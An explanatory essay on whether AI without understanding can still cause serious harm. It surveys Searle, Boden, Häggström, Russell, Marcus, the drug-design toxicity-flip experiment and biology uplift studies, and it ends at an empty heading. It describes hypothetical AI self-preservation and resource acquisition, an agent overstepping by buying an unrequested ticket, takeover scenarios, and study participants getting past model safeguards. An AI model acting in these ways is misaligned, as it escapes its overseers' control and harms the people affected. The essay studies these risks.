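# Can AI Systems That Do Not Understand Still Cause Serious Harm in Human Hands?

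## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer programs that do tasks people need thought to do, such as recognising a face, steering a car, answering a question or writing code. Most of today's systems learned their tasks from examples instead of following rules that people wrote out. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on models of this kind.

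The claim is that AI systems do not really understand anything, so the only danger lies in what people choose to do with them. Many people accept the premise, and some of them also draw the conclusion.

Whether the second half of the claim follows from the first depends on three questions. Does a machine have to understand anything to do harm? Does harm require a human being who intends it? What changes when somebody connects the machine to other systems, so that its output moves money or a vehicle instead of just appearing on a screen? Answering one of these questions need not settle the others. Someone might accept that a program can do damage without understanding anything, and still think that a person always intends the damage.

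### Understanding and competence

The best-known argument that computers do not understand is the Chinese room, a thought experiment in *Minds, brains, and programs* by the philosopher John Searle (1980). Searle imagines himself in a locked room, receiving sheets of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for choosing which characters to hand back, based only on the shapes of the ones he receives. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the sheets they pass in "questions" and the sheets he passes out "answers". In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, even though he still does not understand any Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so running a program is never enough by itself for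 understanding.

*Genuine understanding* is grasping what words or situations mean, as a person does, and not only producing the right output. *Functional competence* is reliably doing a task well, however the performance is produced. The man in the room has no genuine understanding of Chinese but complete functional competence at answering questions in it. The thought experiment works only if he is good at the task, since bad answers would give nobody a reason to think he understood. It is an argument against inferring understanding from ability, and it gives no reason to doubt the ability. Searle took up the question of danger only much later, in 2014.

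Philosophers dispute whether any machine can be said to have genuine understanding. One early reply to Searle was that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosophy lecturer Cheryl Chen gave the sceptical case: we assume that a person who says it is raining knows about weather and has felt rain, but ChatGPT is not "embedded in the world" in that way. In the same article, the researcher Keyon Vafa said that his field has no consensus even on what it means to understand.

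Researchers writing in 2026 mostly keep the distinction between understanding and competence but are less inclined to treat understanding as a yes-or-no question. The most careful treatment, *Machine understanding* by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past measurements, while EQUATION uses Newton's formula, *d* = ½*gt*², and ignores air friction. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in performance (an "ability-based" account) may therefore prefer LOOK-UP. Someone who thinks that it consists in what the system has inside (a "model-based" account) will prefer EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time. When given a time that is not in the table, LOOK-UP fails and EQUATION succeeds. The practical worry about competence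 with little understanding behind it is that a system can fail on cases the test did not cover, and its score cannot be used to predict those failures.

These writers differ on how much understanding language models have. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the human kind that comes with a body and experience. He argues that current models have a good deal of the first within bounded domains but lack the second. Freeborn (2026) goes further in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He counts a system as understanding something when it contains an adequate internal model of that thing, stably tied to the thing itself, that supports reliable prediction. He argues that deep learning systems, which include language models, often meet this standard,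 although their understanding is "fractured", meaning that its parts are only weakly connected.

The flat denial that AI systems understand has lost support, partly because some of the usual reasons for it are poor. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) identify two in *Understanding Large Language Models*. The first is that a program trained only to predict the next word must be simple inside. But evolution "trained" animals only to survive and reproduce, and they came to defend territory and form social bonds. The second is that understanding is all or nothing, so any failure a human would not make proves its absence.

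The failures are still real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, had to decode text in a simple cipher. With the same cipher, it succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely English and 13% of the time when it was unlikely. Newer models do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy. Other models have defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to follow it. The paper concludes that language models do not fully understand, but are not "stochastic parrots" either, the critics' name for programs that string words together by probability without reference to meaning.

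Even if sceptics are right that AI systems understand nothing, the systems can still be dangerous, because they can now do difficult work. Language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, as Keller and Eisenmann note. Some systems have also improved on the best human results. Lin gives the example of AlphaEvolve, in which a language model guides a search through possible solutions. On 67 mathematical problems, it rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several others. A solution can be correct whether or not the system that found it understood it, and the same applies to work that can be used for harm. In one competition, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. An attacker can exploit a weakness in a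 bank's software even if the program that found it doesn't understand what a bank is. Lin therefore warns, as a matter of policy, that people who treat language models as mere parrots understate the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse.

### Connected systems and AI agents

Another early reply to Searle was that a computer would understand if it were put inside a robot, with a camera to see and limbs to act. Searle answered by moving his room into the robot. Some of the Chinese characters that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the arms and legs. He knows none of this and goes on matching symbols. Searle argued that the connection adds no understanding. But it does let him move a metal arm while he thinks he is only sorting paper, without knowing whether anyone is standing next to it.

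A *connected system* is an AI system whose output affects something beyond the screen, such as a computer network, a bank account, a vehicle or an official decision. The connection can be electronic or made by people. For example, a program that scores applicants is a connected system if office staff routinely act on its scores.

Lin describes the connection between a language model and its tools as a loop. The model only produces text. A second program, which Van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, reads some of that text as commands, carries them out (a database query, say, or a change to a file), and puts the result into the model's next input, from which the model predicts more text. An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools connected in this way, such as a command line or a browser, to carry out a task in many steps. Adding tools can greatly change what the system can do,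 even when the model stays the same. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model that its developers linked to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

So a statement about what "AI" can or cannot do means little until we know which system it is about. Chen and colleagues apply the same requirement to statements about understanding, and treat a model with tools as a different subject from the model alone. Acting on the world may even improve a model's grasp of words like "delete", since an agent that deletes a file finds that it can no longer open it. Van Duijn and colleagues raise this idea but know of no test of it. The effect on risk is less speculative. Bengio and colleagues judge that agents pose heightened risks because people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm.

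### Misuse, accident and autonomous action

*Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, and it can happen even when the system works perfectly. For example, a fraudster might use an AI tool to copy a young woman's voice, then call her father and beg him in that voice to send money.

An *accident* is unintended harm that occurs because an AI system failed or behaved unexpectedly. For example, a translation app might turn "one tablet every eight hours" into "eight tablets every hour", and a patient who follows the instruction might be poisoned. People can still be to blame for an accident. The developer, or the pharmacist who relied on the app, may have been careless without intending to harm anyone.

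An *autonomous action* is a step that an AI system takes without being instructed to. For example, someone asks an agent what a flight to Lisbon costs, and the agent buys a ticket. The term does not imply that the system has wishes or plans. The boundary is blurry, since nobody told the agent to open the airline's website either, but a person who asks for a price has in effect asked for that step and not for a purchase. An autonomous action that does unintended harm is one kind of accident.

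The most widely supported sorting of AI risks is similar. Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and they divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse (also "malicious use") | People deliberately use AI systems to cause harm | Fraud and blackmail, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
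| Malfunctions | AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways | False information, faulty code, bad advice; in future, systems that escape human control |
| Systemic risks | Widespread use changes society and the economy | Lost jobs, weakened critical thinking, dependence on AI companions |

The second category corresponds to accidents and includes harmful autonomous actions. In the third, nobody intends the harm, and there may be no fault either. *Structural harm* is a similar but narrower idea. It means harm that comes mainly from incentives and institutions rather than from a malicious user or a malfunction. A single government office can do structural harm, whereas the systemic risks in the report come from use across a whole society. The report leaves out systems built for one task, such as the software of a self-driving car, though its categories fit them well enough.

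The categories in any such scheme can overlap, and Bengio and colleagues say that a risk may fall into several. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide risks differently. Their middle category is misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what people wanted, and they treat accidents as a factor that makes every kind of risk more likely and more severe. They also cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fitted no single category. Because of this overlap, "people are the danger" can be true but incomplete. If a thief steals data through an agent that mishandled passwords, the thief meant harm, but he would have got nothing without the agent's failure.

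### Serious harm and four questions

*Serious harm* here means death or injury, large financial loss, wrongful treatment by a state, or damage to essential services such as energy, transport or hospitals. This bar excludes a chatbot being rude, but it is lower than catastrophe, which discussions of AI risk often concern. Grey and Segerie reserve that word for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, which is less severe than human extinction but far worse than car crashes or unfair lending decisions. The lower bar is fair because the claim that danger lies only in what people choose to do is not restricted to catastrophes. An experiment that harmed nobody can show what a system is able to do, but it should not be counted as a harm.

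A single clear case of serious harm that nobody intended is enough to refute the claim that the danger comes *only* from people who mean harm. No single case can refute the weaker claim that *most* of the danger comes from such people, so testing it requires records of many incidents.

Four questions bring out what matters in each case:

1. What could the system do?
2. What did it fail to grasp?
3. What was it connected to?
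4. Who, if anyone, meant harm?

The second question can be answered without settling what understanding is. It asks what the system's behaviour failed to take into account that a competent person in the same position would have noticed. The fourth question is about intention, and it leaves open whether someone who meant no harm was negligent.

In the Lisbon flight case, the agent could search for tickets and buy them, but it missed the difference between asking for a price and placing an order. Somebody had connected it to a payment card, and nobody meant any harm. Without the card, the same mistake would have produced a wrong sentence on a screen.

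## Searle's argument that machines without understanding threaten no one by themselves

Searle applied his view of computers to the question of danger in October 2014, in a review for The New York Review of Books titled *What Your Computer Can't Know*. One of the books under review was *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that people may one day build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines could destroy humanity. Searle thought the warning rested on a mistake about minds. His argument runs:

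1. Computers have no real beliefs, desires or motives, because they are not conscious.
2. To set out on its own to destroy us, a machine would need real beliefs, desires and motives.
3. Therefore no computer can set out on its own to destroy us.

So, he concluded, superintelligent computers that rise up and kill us all by themselves are not a real danger.

Searle uses the Chinese room to argue that computers have no desires, because any meaning in a program's symbols exists only for the people who use the computer. He offers less support for the claim that a dangerous machine would need real desires. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, points to the passage where Searle asks why it is not enough for a machine to behave in the right way. Searle answers that it is enough for many purposes, and that nobody need care whether a computer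 is conscious if it can fly an aeroplane or win at chess. But he argues that people who fear a *malicious* machine fear its motives, which cannot be real without consciousness.

Searle thought AI could be dangerous. He found it easy to imagine robots that kill every human they recognise because a conscious mind has programmed them to. The scholar Peter Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, sums up Searle's position: computers have no will, and so pose no danger unless people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. This is almost exactly the claim that the danger lies only in what people choose to do, and it goes further than Searle's three steps. Those steps concern machines that set out to destroy us, and leave open whether a machine could do damage in some other way. Levine's own example of nuclear reactions suggests one, since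 a reactor can melt down without anyone wanting it to.

Four years later the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden reached a similar conclusion. Her essay *Robot says: Whatever*, adapted from a lecture she gave in Cambridge, compares AI systems to a Henry James character to whom nobody has ever really mattered, because nothing matters to them either. She argues that the obstacle to all-powerful AI is that computers cannot have needs, cravings or desires, however clever they become. The Michael Dukakis Institute's summary of the essay, *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, explains that living creatures have to seek out resources to stay alive, whereas a computer "couldn't care less". The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) recalls her answer to people who asked whether robots would take over: "they certainly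 won't want to". Because Boden's argument starts from the needs of living things, it could survive even if the Chinese room argument failed.

Both arguments depend on the disputed claim that computers have no real desires. Ball reports in *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn’t conscious* that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said machines are already conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth strongly disagrees. Conscious Entities' *Meh bots* (2018), a blog post about Boden's lecture, accepts that no current computer has anything like human motivation, but says the lecture doesn't convincingly explain why none ever could. The dispute matters less than it seems to, because the objections that follow work even if Searle and Boden are right that computers have no real desires.

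Velcro City's *Cold equations in the care vacuum* quotes Boden's warning that too much reliance on computer "carers", none of which can really care, would betray the dignity of the people who depend on them. A care home might cause this harm without meaning to, by buying the machines because it cannot find enough nurses. The machines' inability to care, which was Boden's reason not to fear a takeover, is the source of the harm here.

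### Desires that steer without being real

Häggström does not find the Chinese room convincing, but he grants it for the sake of argument, along with the claim that no computer has real desires. He argues that it does not follow that computers are safe.

Häggström starts from Searle's admission that a program running on a silicon chip could, in principle, reproduce the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. Suppose somebody makes such a copy of a particular woman. If Searle is right, the copy has no beliefs or desires. But since it behaves as she does, something in it must play the role that beliefs and desires play in her. Häggström calls these structures *z-beliefs* and *z-desires*, after "zombie", philosophers' name for a being that acts like a person but has no inner experience. If the woman can come to believe that Manchester United will win the league next year, the copy can come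 to z-believe it. She could also come to want humanity wiped out, so unless Searle withdraws his admission, he has to accept that the copy could come to z-want the same thing and would then act as she would.

Since a copied brain may sound far-fetched, Häggström turns to chess programs, which already play far better than any human. The program he describes looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position it reaches, using a formula with many adjustable parameters. It sets these parameters by playing a great many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the changes that seem to win. It might end up giving high scores to positions that combine certain pawn arrangements with both rooks on the c-file, one of the columns of the board. From then on it will tend to move its rooks there. It has formed a z-desire that no programmer gave it, in the service of its overall z-desire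 to win. Its opponent has to deal with the rooks whether or not the desire is real, which is why Häggström calls the z "utterly inconsequential".

Häggström finally moves from chess to Bostrom's favourite example, a superintelligent machine programmed to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that people will try to stop it from turning the galaxy into paperclips, and forms a new aim to get rid of them. Searle would have to say this cannot happen, because the machine has no real desires and makes no real decisions. But if a chess program can form a z-desire about rooks without supervision, Häggström sees no reason why a far more capable program could not form one about people.

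The reply shows that a machine could set out on a destructive course without real desires, but not that any machine will. A chess program can "want" only what its formula can express, and the formula does not represent people. To z-want humanity gone, a system would need a working model of people and of what they might do to it, as well as the means to act. Whether future systems will have these is an engineering question, and knowing that the systems are not conscious does not help answer it.

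Searle could insist that to "set out" to do something is to intend it, and that only a mind can intend. Then his conclusion is true more or less by definition, but it no longer helps anyone judge whether they are safe. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) makes the same point bluntly in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, arguing that the danger of AI is in its behaviour and that whether it is conscious is irrelevant. He notes that Google has had to go to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe. He also quotes Searle's remark that if the inner processes are wrong, the resulting behaviour is "irrelevant", and says that Searle has this backwards. That is a little unfair, because Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and inner processes may well be what matters for reproducing a mind, even though the safety of a person in front of a self-driving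 car depends on the car's behaviour.

### A goal that leaves something out

Häggström's paperclip machine ends up with something like hostility towards people, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a danger that does not require it. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) replied to several sceptics, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that AI would remain a tool because it would be a very long time before anyone could build a machine human-like enough to be malevolent. Russell answered that the main concern is "the ability to make high-quality decisions", not consciousness.

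He meant quality in a technical sense. Suppose that a system can choose among several actions. For each action *a*, it calculates the expected utility

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

that is, it takes every possible outcome *s*, multiplies the probability that the action leads to it by the value U that the designer has assigned to it, and adds up the results. A high-quality decision is one with a high expected utility. Nothing in the formula refers to understanding or malice. But a human designer has to specify U, and people find it very hard to write down everything they value.

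Russell argued that if a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. He compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Suppose a hospital program divides 100 nurse-hours a day among operations, emergency admissions and night-time checks on sleeping patients. Its objective includes only the number of operations and the number of emergencies treated, so *n* is 3 and *k* is 2. An hour spent on night checks adds nothing to the objective, while an hour in the operating theatre does. If hours are scarce, the program gives the checks none at all, and a patient who stops breathing at three in the morning may lie undiscovered. A clumsy program might leave a few hours for the checks by mistake, but a better one would find the optimum and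 leave none.

Russell also predicted that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. This contradicts Boden, who thought that only living things have a reason to seek resources, since only they have needs. The psychologist Steven Pinker took a view close to hers. He argued that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and saw no reason why an intelligent robot should want to depose its masters. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, answers him with an argument of Bostrom's. It accepts Pinker's point about final goals, which could be anything, but argues that very different final goals can call for the same means. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits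 of pi could use more computers, and would do better if nobody could switch it off. Russell's prediction is about machines that did not exist when he wrote, but the hospital example does not depend on such machines.

Searle could reply to Russell that the program does not really decide anything. He argued similarly that Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not literally play chess because it was not conscious of a threatened queen or of anything else. MIRI responds by asking you to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush you. You would want to know which outcomes the machine tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it meets a definition of "chess player". The arithmetic in Russell's argument likewise does not depend on whether we call the result a decision.

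Another possible reply is that a machine without consciousness could never become capable enough to matter, but Searle cannot use it. He accepts that an unconscious program can fly planes and could even reproduce everything a human brain outwardly does. MIRI does concede that nobody can rule the claim out, since we do not know what consciousness does for human planning.

Searle might also say that he was discussing only malicious machines, but in that case he was not addressing Bostrom's book. Bostrom wrote there that he made no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have true intentionality, meaning thoughts that are really about something, because the question seemed irrelevant to his concerns. MIRI notes that Searle does not mention this passage.

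Searle's best answer is that a person wrote the goal. If the hospital program lets a patient die, the fault lies with whoever left night checks out of the objective, so the danger still came from human beings. That is true, and it matters for deciding who should pay or resign. But it differs from Searle's original claim, because the programmer of his killer robots wants people dead, while the designer of the hospital program wants them treated. If "people are the danger" covers both cases, it means only that people built the machine, which is not in dispute.

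MIRI's one real example fits the case of the designer who meant well. In 2012, faulty code in Knight Capital's trading software made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. The software had no malice and its programmers did not intend the trades, but the loss is easily large enough to count as serious harm. The example is only an analogy for AI, because the cause was an ordinary bug and not a capable system pursuing a goal too well.

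### Mediocre systems with wide access

Searle and Boden find it reassuring that machines do not understand. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also thinks language models understand little, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In his 2023 article *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he called such models an "off-ramp" on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less everything a human mind can. He did not expect machines to improve themselves out of human control any time soon, but he worried about "mediocre AI", his name for systems that are unreliable yet widely deployed.

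Marcus used "widely deployed" to refer to both how many people use a system and how much access it has to the world. His example was Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, although the models of the time often made things up. He argued that the critical variable is power, not intelligence, and that power often comes down to access, since a single fool with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

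On this view the lack of understanding is a cause of the danger. A system that does not grasp what a payment is for, or what a patient needs, will sometimes do the wrong thing without any sign of doubt, and the damage depends on what people have given it access to. Marcus's machine is dangerous because it is not good enough at its task, unlike Bostrom's, whose danger comes from its skill.

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and "mediocre" no longer describes the best of them at many tasks. That weakens his argument only partly, because people give a more reliable system more to do, so a falling error rate does not guarantee less harm. To take invented figures, a system that makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 actions and takes 10,000 actions a day will make about 10 such mistakes daily. If its successor makes one only once in 100,000 actions but takes 10 million a day, it will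 make about 100. Progress has also been uneven. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a toddler with a gun can still be deadly, and argues that the first society-wide harms will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

Marcus thought accidents were only part of the problem, and not the most urgent part. He cited a warning from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that language models would make fraud faster and more convincing, and he urged people to think less about robots taking over and more about what criminals and terrorists might do. One reader commented approvingly that the present risk is malevolent humans using AI, not malevolent AI. That comment covers only half of what Marcus had written, because wide access helps criminals but also lets an unreliable system do more damage,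 even when nobody intends harm.

### Where the experts part ways

People still hold these positions, and one study gives a rough count of who holds them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about the risks of AI. The podcast is a series of long interviews, and its guests include many AI researchers and executives. The study covered 491 episodes, almost all of those released from April 2018 to March 2026.

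For each guest, two language models independently summarised what the person had said about AI risk and broke it down into conclusions and their premises, including unstated ones. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. This process yielded 1,943 conclusions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the summaries, accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented.

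Of these conclusions, 209 were about whether AI could wipe out humanity or do comparable damage. The models labelled 87 of them optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then had the models group the arguments by the mechanism each used. Eight speakers, with one argument each, attributed the risk to human misuse, not AI agency. Their shared reasoning, which is close to Searle's, is that AI systems are tools without an independent will and that the harm comes from human decisions that the tools enable or amplify. Another five speakers argued, much as Boden did, that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection and that machines, which people design, lack it.

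The most common mechanism on the pessimistic side was Russell's, which twelve speakers described. In it, very capable systems have goals that do not match human welfare, and they acquire resources and protect themselves to reach those goals. Only four speakers described a hostile uprising like those in the *Terminator* films. Searle's argument applies to the uprising scenario and hardly affects Russell's.

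Both camps worry about human actors, as Koçak and colleagues observe. Seven of the pessimistic speakers feared that governments or companies would use AI to control whole populations, and three feared that it would help malevolent people cause a catastrophe. The camps differ over whether misuse replaces the danger from autonomous systems or adds to it. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine said that current risks have more to do with human misuse, and with systems that are not safe or reliable enough, than with systems that are too capable.

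To find out which premises divide the sides, the researchers paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. In 7,477 pairs they found at least one point where the two arguments made incompatible claims. They then looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. If people disagreed about everything equally, each type of premise would account for the same share of root disagreements as it does of premises. It does not:

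| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is or was the case) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional (what a word means) | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The two sides mostly agree about current facts and about which outcomes would be bad. They disagree about how AI will develop and what it will cause. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects capability to grow gradually, with time to add safeguards at each stage, and expects well-behaved AI systems to help against any that go wrong. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, thinks some failures would allow no second chance. Neither position depends on whether the machine understands anything.

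The counts are weak evidence about experts in general, because Fridman chooses his guests and a guest who never raised misuse may still worry about it. The study also did not assess which arguments are sound. Still, if the disagreement is mainly about causes and forecasts, evidence about what AI systems have done should be able to change people's views.

### What each view predicts

On a narrow reading, Searle and Boden predict only that no machine will turn on people out of its own hatred or ambition. Even an accident that killed many people would not contradict that prediction. Levine's broader reading of Searle is easier to test because it implies that every serious harm can be traced back to a person who misused the system.

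If Russell is right, some serious harms should come from systems that did well by the measure their designers gave them but damaged something the measure left out. Häggström suggests in his reply that such systems may also take steps towards their goals that nobody told them to take. If Marcus is right, some harms should come from systems that did their work badly and that somebody had let act unchecked. Taking away their access would have prevented those harms, even if the systems had remained just as unreliable.

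Russell and Marcus could both be right, about different cases or even the same one, but they disagree about whether a better grasp of the situation would have made harm less likely. Marcus thinks it would. Russell thinks that depends on the system's goal, because a better picture of the world makes a system with the wrong goal better at achieving it.

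## The drug-design program that was asked for poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses AI to search for new medicines, mostly for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about how such software might be misused, which its scientists had never considered. To prepare the talk, chief executive Sean Ekins and his colleague Fabio Urbina tried misusing one of their own programs. They and two co-authors published the result in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2022.

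### One reversed preference

Programs of this kind have two parts, a generator and a scoring model. The generator has learned from known molecules which arrangements of atoms are plausible, and it assembles new ones much as a language model assembles new sentences. The scoring model predicts each candidate's properties, such as how strongly it acts on a chosen protein in the body and how poisonous it is, and combines the predictions into a single number. The search then moves towards molecules like those that scored well. People choose the goal of the search. Alex MacKerell, a drug-design researcher who took no part in the experiment, told Scientific American for its article *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the network works out which roads lead to a destination.

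A much simplified score for a molecule *m* would be

score(*m*) = effect(*m*) − toxicity(*m*).

Suppose two candidates both have a predicted effect of 8, but one has a predicted toxicity of 1 and the other of 9. Subtracting toxicity from effect gives scores of 7 and −1, so the program selects the safer one. If somebody changes the minus sign to a plus, without altering anything the program has learned about chemistry, the scores become 9 and 17, and it selects the poison.

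Ekins and Urbina made essentially this change. The software normally penalised toxicity, and they had it reward toxicity instead, according to *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a news item from King's College London, a co-author's university. They needed a little programming, freely available data and a five-year-old computer. In under six hours the program produced about 40,000 candidates, including several known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the scoring model rated as even more toxic. One of the known weapons was a nerve agent whose exact structure nobody had entered. Urbina told Scientific American that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The company had already used the same program to look for drugs that act on the nerve agent's target in the body, as treatments for conditions such as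 Alzheimer's disease.

Nobody thinks this program understood what a poison is; it treated toxicity as a number to lower or raise. A chemist given the same instruction would have known that such molecules kill people, and might have refused or asked what they were for. The program could do neither, and its ignorance did not spoil the list. The search for poisons differed from a search for medicines only in what the people who set the score intended.

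The experiment is some of the best evidence for the claim that people are the danger. It fits Searle's picture of a machine that is deadly because a conscious mind set it up to be. But it also shows why the premise that AI systems understand nothing is little comfort. Developers can train a language model to refuse many harmful requests, though not all. The drug-design program had no way to recognise a harmful request, so any safeguard had to come from outside it.

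In principle, a typing error could have produced the same list. The error would probably have done little harm, because a drug company tests its candidates for safety before giving them to anyone. Someone looking for poisons, however, would have a reason to try to make the compounds on the list.

### Between a list and a weapon

Ekins and Urbina felt uneasy about having run the program at all. They decided not to narrow the results down by computer or make any of the molecules, and the experiment harmed nobody. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thought they were right to stop once they had shown that the threat was possible.

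The experiment is weaker evidence of what such a program can do than the figure of 40,000 suggests. No one has tested the predicted toxicity of the new molecules, and a scoring model can be wrong, particularly about molecules unlike those it learned from. Some may be harmless, and others impossible to make. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that AI-designed proteins often fail to work as intended, and researchers have to test them to find the few that do. Someone with a correct design would still need materials, equipment, the skill to make the substance without being poisoned, and a way to deliver it to the victims. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice.

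For the meantime, the researchers suggested a waiting list on which users would have to prove their credentials, and an online interface that could limit what the program generated and for whom. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that regulation might be premature, since nobody had shown that the technology could readily lead to a weapon. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the making of a weapon. Few developers have adopted restrictions since. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology, in which only 3% had any safeguard.

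Both sides can agree that the program's output becomes dangerous when somebody takes it to a laboratory that can make the molecule, or to a company that makes molecules to order. The program itself was connected only to a screen, but a person who carries its output to a laboratory makes it part of a connected system. Some of these connections now need little human involvement. Asia Times' *Humanity isn’t ready for AI’s biological threat* reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026 that the model GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 biological experiments by itself.

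### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection applies to a program that only proposes molecules. Language models can also explain procedures and help when something goes wrong, so they might provide some of the skill that an attacker lacks. Researchers call this help *uplift* and measure it by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Almost all the evidence concerns biology, because chemical risks have had less attention. The evidence is also indirect, because a real test of weapon-making could break national laws or international treaties. Researchers instead set harmless tasks that require similar skills.

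Bengio and colleagues reviewed this evidence in early 2026 and found it mixed. OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures on paper. One uplift study had found that models without safeguards helped substantially with planning tasks related to biological weapons, while earlier studies had found little or no help. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice.

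Two larger studies followed in February 2026, and they seem at first to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covered only work done on a screen. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had a science background and could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models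 despite the safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the other study, tested novices in a laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They switched off the models' safety filters. The participants received training only in safety and, beforehand, in how to use a language model. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

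Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. Participants with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, and they got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, and their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range of uncertainty ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

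The participants in the two studies had largely the same generation of models, so most of the difference in results must come from their tasks. A person with a good model could answer a hard biology question and still fail at the lab work.

### What the laboratory result means

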